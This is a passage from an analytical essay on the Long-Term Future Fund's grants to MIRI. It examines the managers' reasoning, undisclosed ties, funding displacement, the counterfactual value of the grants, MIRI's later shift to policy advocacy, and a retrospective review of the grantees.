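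Finally, too much money can do harm. An organisation may hire too many people or lose focus, and large sums can raise the stakes of internal disputes and attract people who want to exploit the organisation. Heavy funding for one organisation can also harm the rest of its field. These are sensible worries about multimillion-dollar grants, but a sum of about 1% of MIRI's annual spending could hardly have caused such problems.

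Habryka was still "confused about the marginal value of giving MIRI more money" and promised to think about it before the next round. The $50,000 grant doesn't follow clearly from either side of his argument, since the Fund had little reason to give anything if MIRI had little room for more funding, and $50,000 was much too small if MIRI was far better than the alternatives and would stay that way. The grant makes most sense as a modest vote of confidence from someone who hadn't decided.

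### How CFAR and Ought compare

CFAR got three times as much as MIRI in April 2019, although Habryka had more doubts about CFAR. He thought its workshops had done a lot of good. But all its founding staff and many other early employees had left, it seemed to be struggling to attract talented people, and its current staff seemed less interested in the introductory workshops that he valued most.

CFAR also urgently needed money. It had skipped its usual autumn fundraiser because it felt it had made serious mistakes over a panel set up to handle community disputes, and it wanted to investigate before asking for donations. Habryka thought there was a good chance that, without a grant, CFAR would have to let many of its staff go. He considered $150,000 enough for CFAR to avoid drastic measures until the next round, when he hoped to know more.

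So Habryka gave more weight to MIRI's need for money than to his high opinion of it. He called MIRI one of the most competent teams working on the long-term future, but he didn't suggest that it would have to cut anything without the Fund's money.

Ought's grant rose from $10,000 to $50,000, the same amount MIRI received. Matt Wage wrote that the reasons for funding Ought were largely unchanged, except that the managers now also wanted to help it diversify its funding, almost all of which came from two sources. MIRI depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, but Habryka didn't make this argument for MIRI's grant, and $50,000 would have reduced that dependence very little.

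### Did the managers disclose their ties to MIRI?

The fund managers disclosed their most important tie to MIRI in the comments under CEA's announcement, but not in the grant write-ups. In his reply to Dunja there in October 2018, Fallshaw explained that he had joined MIRI's board in 2014, had recently had to give up the position and was spending almost half his time on MIRI projects. Donors could also learn from the comments that he advised BERI, another of MIRI's funders, and had chosen the rest of the committee.

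In the April write-ups, Habryka was much more open about his ties to two other grantees. Right after his MIRI entry, he explained that he was technically a CFAR employee, because CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong, where he worked. He also disclosed that he shared a house with another grantee. His MIRI entry has no such note, though he gave MIRI credit for LessWrong, among other projects.

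The Fund also relied on MIRI's judgement in the same round in which it was deciding whether to fund MIRI. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers doing deconfusion work, and wrote that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of all three projects. None of this shows that the ties affected either MIRI grant, but they were close enough to deserve a mention alongside each one.

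Fallshaw left the committee in mid-2019. According to a commenter on the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)*, he cited a lack of time. The commenter thought his work had increased at MIRI and at Bellroy, a company he co-founded. CEA had a general conflict-of-interest policy for all its funds. The Long-Term Future Fund's *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, a first draft of stricter rules covering a wider range of relationships, came after both grants.

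### The April 2020 grant

A year after Habryka promised to think further, the Fund doubled its grant to MIRI to $100,000. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) shows that this was about a fifth of the round's $488,350 and tied with a grant to 80,000 Hours as the largest. This time Helen Toner wrote the explanation.

Toner's write-up was franker than the earlier ones about how hard MIRI was to judge. Much of MIRI's public work didn't fit any established discipline, and the case for it depended on guesses about how AI research would develop. MIRI also kept much of its research private. Toner still thought there was enough evidence that MIRI was doing good work, and pointed to the team's track record, some recent hires and a decision theory paper that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted.

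The paper gave the Fund a favourable verdict from outside experts, which Habryka's case had lacked. When EA Funds (2020) copied the report to the Effective Altruism Forum, readers disagreed about how much this verdict mattered. One argued that a single accepted paper in probably a couple of years was an extremely low bar, which many doctoral students meet on their own. Others replied that the journal ranked fourth among general philosophy journals in one poll and seemed to accept only about 5% of submissions. The first reader conceded that publishing there was harder than expected, but still didn't think it counted significantly in favour of an organisation of MIRI's size. The paper was also little help in judging MIRI's private research, because decision theory belonged to its older, more public programme.

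Toner didn't discuss MIRI's finances or what another $100,000 would add, although these questions had held Habryka back. In the same report, Wage justified the grant to 80,000 Hours partly on the grounds that it had missed its fundraising target. He also praised Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for publishing enough that donors could tell whether to keep funding it.

Habryka had still not published his own answer by April 2020. In the report on the November 2019 round, he had planned to publish more detailed reasoning within a few weeks (Habryka, 2019), but he now put the chance of longer write-ups for either round at about 40%. The pandemic had upset his plans, and he was cutting back his work for the Fund because he had become less excited about the good it could do at the margin.

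## Did the grants make a difference?

Habryka asked what MIRI would do with more money, which assumes that the Fund's grants increased MIRI's total funding. They may not have, because when a recipient has a much larger backer, that backer can respond by giving less.

### Would MIRI have had the money anyway?

Funding displacement is what happens when one funder's grant leads another to give less to the same recipient. Suppose the Fund gives x dollars and another funder cuts its own gift by a fraction f of that amount. The recipient then gains only

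(1 − f)x

For the April 2019 grant, x is $50,000. The values of f here are assumed.

| f | Cut by the other funder | MIRI's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 0.2 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.5 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 0.9 | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 | $50,000 | $0 |

The other funder still has the money that MIRI doesn't gain, so it isn't wasted. If f were 1 for Open Philanthropy, the Fund's donors would in effect have paid for whatever Open Philanthropy chose to support next. The value of f could also be negative, if other donors treat a grant as a recommendation and give more.

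The best evidence about f is how Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, set the size of its own 2019 grant. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) that it saw much the same pros and cons as in its earlier write-ups, but that its committee's combined judgements had set the final figure. It didn't give the committee members' reasons or mention what other funders were giving. Its earlier reasoning was mainly about the research. It explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) that it had given only $500,000 in 2016 because it was unconvinced by MIRI's approach and found the technical quality hard to evaluate. If the committee members reasoned the same way, a $50,000 grant to MIRI from another funder gave them little reason to vote for a smaller amount.

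The committee averaged its members' votes, which would also have reduced any displacement. If one member of a five-person committee lowered their vote by the full $50,000 and the others ignored the Fund's grant, the average would fall by $10,000, so f would be 0.2.

Open Philanthropy lists February 2019 as the award date, and the Fund didn't publish its recommendations until April. The committee could have known about the $40,000 from November, but it could have allowed for the $50,000 only by predicting it. It is less clear whether the committee allowed for the Fund's grants in later decisions. Open Philanthropy added $540,000 to the award in November 2019, and MIRI had said in April that the amount for 2020 was still undecided, apart from a minimum of about $1.06 million. A committee member who voted for what MIRI seemed to need would have looked at MIRI's reserves, which by then included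 the Fund's money. Beckstead also worked at Open Philanthropy while advising the Fund, so each organization could easily have known the other's plans.

So f was probably close to 0 for the original 2019 award, and nobody outside Open Philanthropy can say what it was afterwards. But even if MIRI kept every dollar, the grants made no difference unless MIRI did something it wouldn't have done without them.

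MIRI's finances in 2020 suggest that it didn't need the money to carry out its plans. In April MIRI (2020) reported that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had given it $300,000 when it had expected $600,000. The shortfall was more than three times the Fund's two grants combined, and MIRI told donors to lower its estimated reserves accordingly. By December it expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million that year, about $600,000 more than its central forecast, largely because of relocating staff and taking precautions during the pandemic. Yet MIRI announced in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that it would hold no formal fundraiser that winter, because it already had strong support and its research plans were unsettled. Open Philanthropy's record grant that spring made this easier, and the fund managers couldn't have foreseen that grant in 2019. Still, since MIRI could absorb changes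 of this size, it probably wouldn't have dropped a project for lack of $50,000.

### The audit of the April round

Gaensbauer, who had criticised the Fund in 2018 for letting donations pile up, was much happier with the April 2019 round. In a comment under the Fund's post, Gaensbauer judged that 20 of the 23 recommendations, worth $673,150 or 73% of the money, were ones that neither individual donors nor large funders would have found or funded without the Fund. The other three were for MIRI, CFAR and Ought, which Gaensbauer treated as the sort of recipient that Open Philanthropy already tended to support.

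Gaensbauer also gave a more cautious count, which excluded four recommendations that several commenters had questioned: the Harry Potter books, two grants to people without a specific project, and $70,000 for the forecasting platform Metaculus. That left 16 recommendations worth $535,150, or 58% of the money.

A reader called the comment an audit and asked, in *Should EA grantmaking be subject to independent audit*, whether the community should pay for one after every round. Gaensbauer replied that it was originally meant only as a comment on the Fund's general direction. That is a fairer description, because the count sorts grants by type of recipient and doesn't measure what would have happened without them. It assumes that individuals and small projects, unlike established organisations, would otherwise have gone unfunded.

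The first assumption is doubtful in several cases. One forecasting researcher already had grants from two other funders and applied to the Fund because of logistical trouble with them. CEA's own grants programme had considered paying for an AI safety camp before agreeing that the Fund should pay for it. Another CEA fund split the cost of a psychologist's research post.

The two recommendations that CEA never paid are even better evidence, since they show what happened without the Fund's money. In both cases, a private donor paid instead. Those donors may have learned of the projects from the Fund, which would then deserve some credit for finding them, but its money wasn't needed.

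The second assumption fails for CFAR. Habryka thought that without a grant CFAR might have to lay off many of its staff, so Gaensbauer's count leaves out what may have been the largest effect of the round. MIRI probably would have managed without its grant, but because it had reserves and other funders rather than because it was well established.

### What else could the money have done?

The Fund had money left over in both rounds, including more than $270,000 in April, so the managers could have funded another small project without taking anything from MIRI. In November they had lacked the time to assess many of the small projects that interested them, and time was still short in April. In the comments under the Fund's post, Habryka wrote that one common reason for turning down an application was that the plan seemed good but he couldn't assess the applicant without spending far more time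 than he had. He also wrote that he would probably recommend a grant in the next round to the EA Hotel, which gave free accommodation in Blackpool, England, to people working on effective altruism projects. So there were good uses for the money, but the managers weren't yet ready to approve them.

The 20 grants to individuals and smaller projects averaged about $34,000. The $50,000 grant to MIRI would have paid for one or two more of them, and the two MIRI grants together for two or three. If managers' time continued to limit how many grants the Fund could make, the extra money would have gone unspent. If money later became the limit, the MIRI grants reduced the amount available to later applicants by the same amount.

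Under EA Funds' November post, the commenter who had doubted that established organisations needed the money also estimated that small and new projects could use more than $1 million beyond what they were getting, counting only those very likely to do good. The commenter thought two oversimplified ideas had hidden this gap: that the field was short of talent and not money, and that Open Philanthropy's arrival had solved the funding problem. Both were roughly true of large, proven organisations, but small projects lacked money as well as advisers and contacts who could vouch for them. Another reader added that a failed application hurts a small group more, because its most talented people have to spend their time writing it.

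The manager who replied said the Fund could comfortably give about $1 million to small projects under its existing structure, and would have preferred other funders to cover anything beyond that. The April recommendations for individuals and small projects came to two-thirds of that $1 million in one round.

There is a reasonable case for funding familiar organisations when a fund manager's time is scarcer than money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager needs one hour to approve $50,000 for a familiar organisation and ten hours to approve $30,000 for a stranger. The manager then grants $50,000 per hour to the organisation and $3,000 per hour to the stranger, so an hour does equal good either way if a dollar to the organisation does 6% as much good as a dollar to the stranger.

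One large grant also costs less to process than several small ones. Habryka guessed that each grant cost CEA about $2,000 in staff time and other overheads, though commenters thought this was high and he lowered some of his figures. At $2,000 each, five grants of $10,000 would cost $10,000 to process, while a single grant of $50,000 would cost $2,000.

This argument has a weakness in MIRI's case. The managers could approve MIRI quickly partly because they apparently didn't assess its private research, which might have taken longer than vetting an unfamiliar applicant. They could also have kept unspent money for the next round, when someone might have had time for a closer assessment.

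The Fund also couldn't easily buy more of its managers' time. A reader suggested paying the managers, who were volunteers, partly so they would keep answering questions from the public. Habryka replied that pay wouldn't make much difference to any of them, except perhaps Zhu. Another commenter pointed out that most people who could do the job already had full-time work of comparable importance.

The MIRI grants probably took little funding away from small projects at the time. This is only a modest defence of them, since it depends on the Fund having had more money than it could assess uses for.

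### What became of the research

The managers had justified the November 2018 grant by the new research directions MIRI had described in an update. About two years later, MIRI stopped pursuing those directions as its main work. Soares wrote in MIRI's December 2020 update that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing their main efforts on it.

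Soares didn't know why. The researchers might have carried out the idea badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the underlying theory might have been wrong. The decision was partly about speed, because alignment researchers needed to finish their work before AGI arrived and he thought this project was moving too slowly for that. He and others still had some hope for the theory. A few staff members tried to rescue the work, while others moved to different experiments or left MIRI.

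MIRI's other research continued, and the update named two pieces as its most interesting public work of the year. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" offered a new way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" dealt with how to reason when every hypothesis under consideration may be false. Hubinger also published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. All this was closer to the research outsiders could already judge in 2018 than to the work MIRI had been expanding to do.

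The failure doesn't prove that the grant was a mistake. A funder that backs ambitious research should expect most of it to fail, and the managers had called this only "one promising approach". But Habryka's main evidence that MIRI could make progress was logical induction. That result came from the older programme and turned out to be a poor predictor of how the new one would do.

MIRI later moved away from technical research as its main activity. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that its new top priority was public communication and policy change. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. In a companion post on communications, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down that development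 worldwide.

This reversed MIRI's position at the time of the grants. In 2018 it had thought it would do more good by working on the problem than by persuading others to care about it. By the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) was describing technical research as its main focus "from 2000 to ~2022" and asking donors to support its public warnings about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Its work that year centred on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

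MIRI's 2025 fundraiser was its first since 2019. According to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), individual supporters gave about $1.8 million, and matching donations brought the total to $3.4 million, against a goal of $6 million. With further large donations, MIRI roughly tripled its reserves, and in June 2026 it said this would let it hire with much more confidence. That autumn MIRI was publishing memos for policymakers, including one that collected signs that China was willing to discuss AI governance.

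### Did anyone review the grants afterwards?

The Fund's managers had promised no follow-up on the MIRI grants, but an outside researcher, Nuño Sempere, later looked at both rounds. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), he searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for signs of what each recipient had achieved.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
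| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Five more grants, worth $195,000, went unrated because of possible conflicts of interest. That brings the total to 28, the same as the number of awards and recommendations in the two rounds, so both MIRI grants are probably among them. But Sempere published only two individual ratings, neither for MIRI, and shared the full list privately with some of the Fund's managers. Bad reviews might have hurt people who had taken sensible risks, and the ratings were too speculative to justify that harm.

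An internet search is also a weak test of an organisation that keeps its results private. Sempere followed up and found that some recipients who seemed to have done nothing had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

The two published ratings show that small grants are much easier to follow. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and over the next two years his average audience rose from about 20,000 views to 107,000. Miles had other income, and it is still uncertain whether those viewers did anything useful as a result, but there was an output to count. The organiser of a community centre in Moscow reported that his $50,000 grant had kept it open until 2020.

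Nobody can trace what the Fund's $50,000 for MIRI achieved. The donation was unrestricted, so it joined MIRI's other donations and paid for about 1% of MIRI's work. Even a grant for a named project would have been hard to follow, since MIRI could have moved its own money elsewhere. If a programmer cost, say, $200,000 a year, $50,000 would have paid for three months' work, but only if MIRI had a good candidate it couldn't otherwise afford. If it didn't, the money went into reserves, where it may have stayed until MIRI had changed its strategy.

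Even with a perfect measure of MIRI's output, an evaluator trying to detect the effect of 1% more money would need to know what MIRI would have achieved without it to within less than 1%. MIRI couldn't predict even its own spending that closely. It forecast spending of $6.4 million to $7.4 million for 2020 and spent slightly more than $7.4 million.
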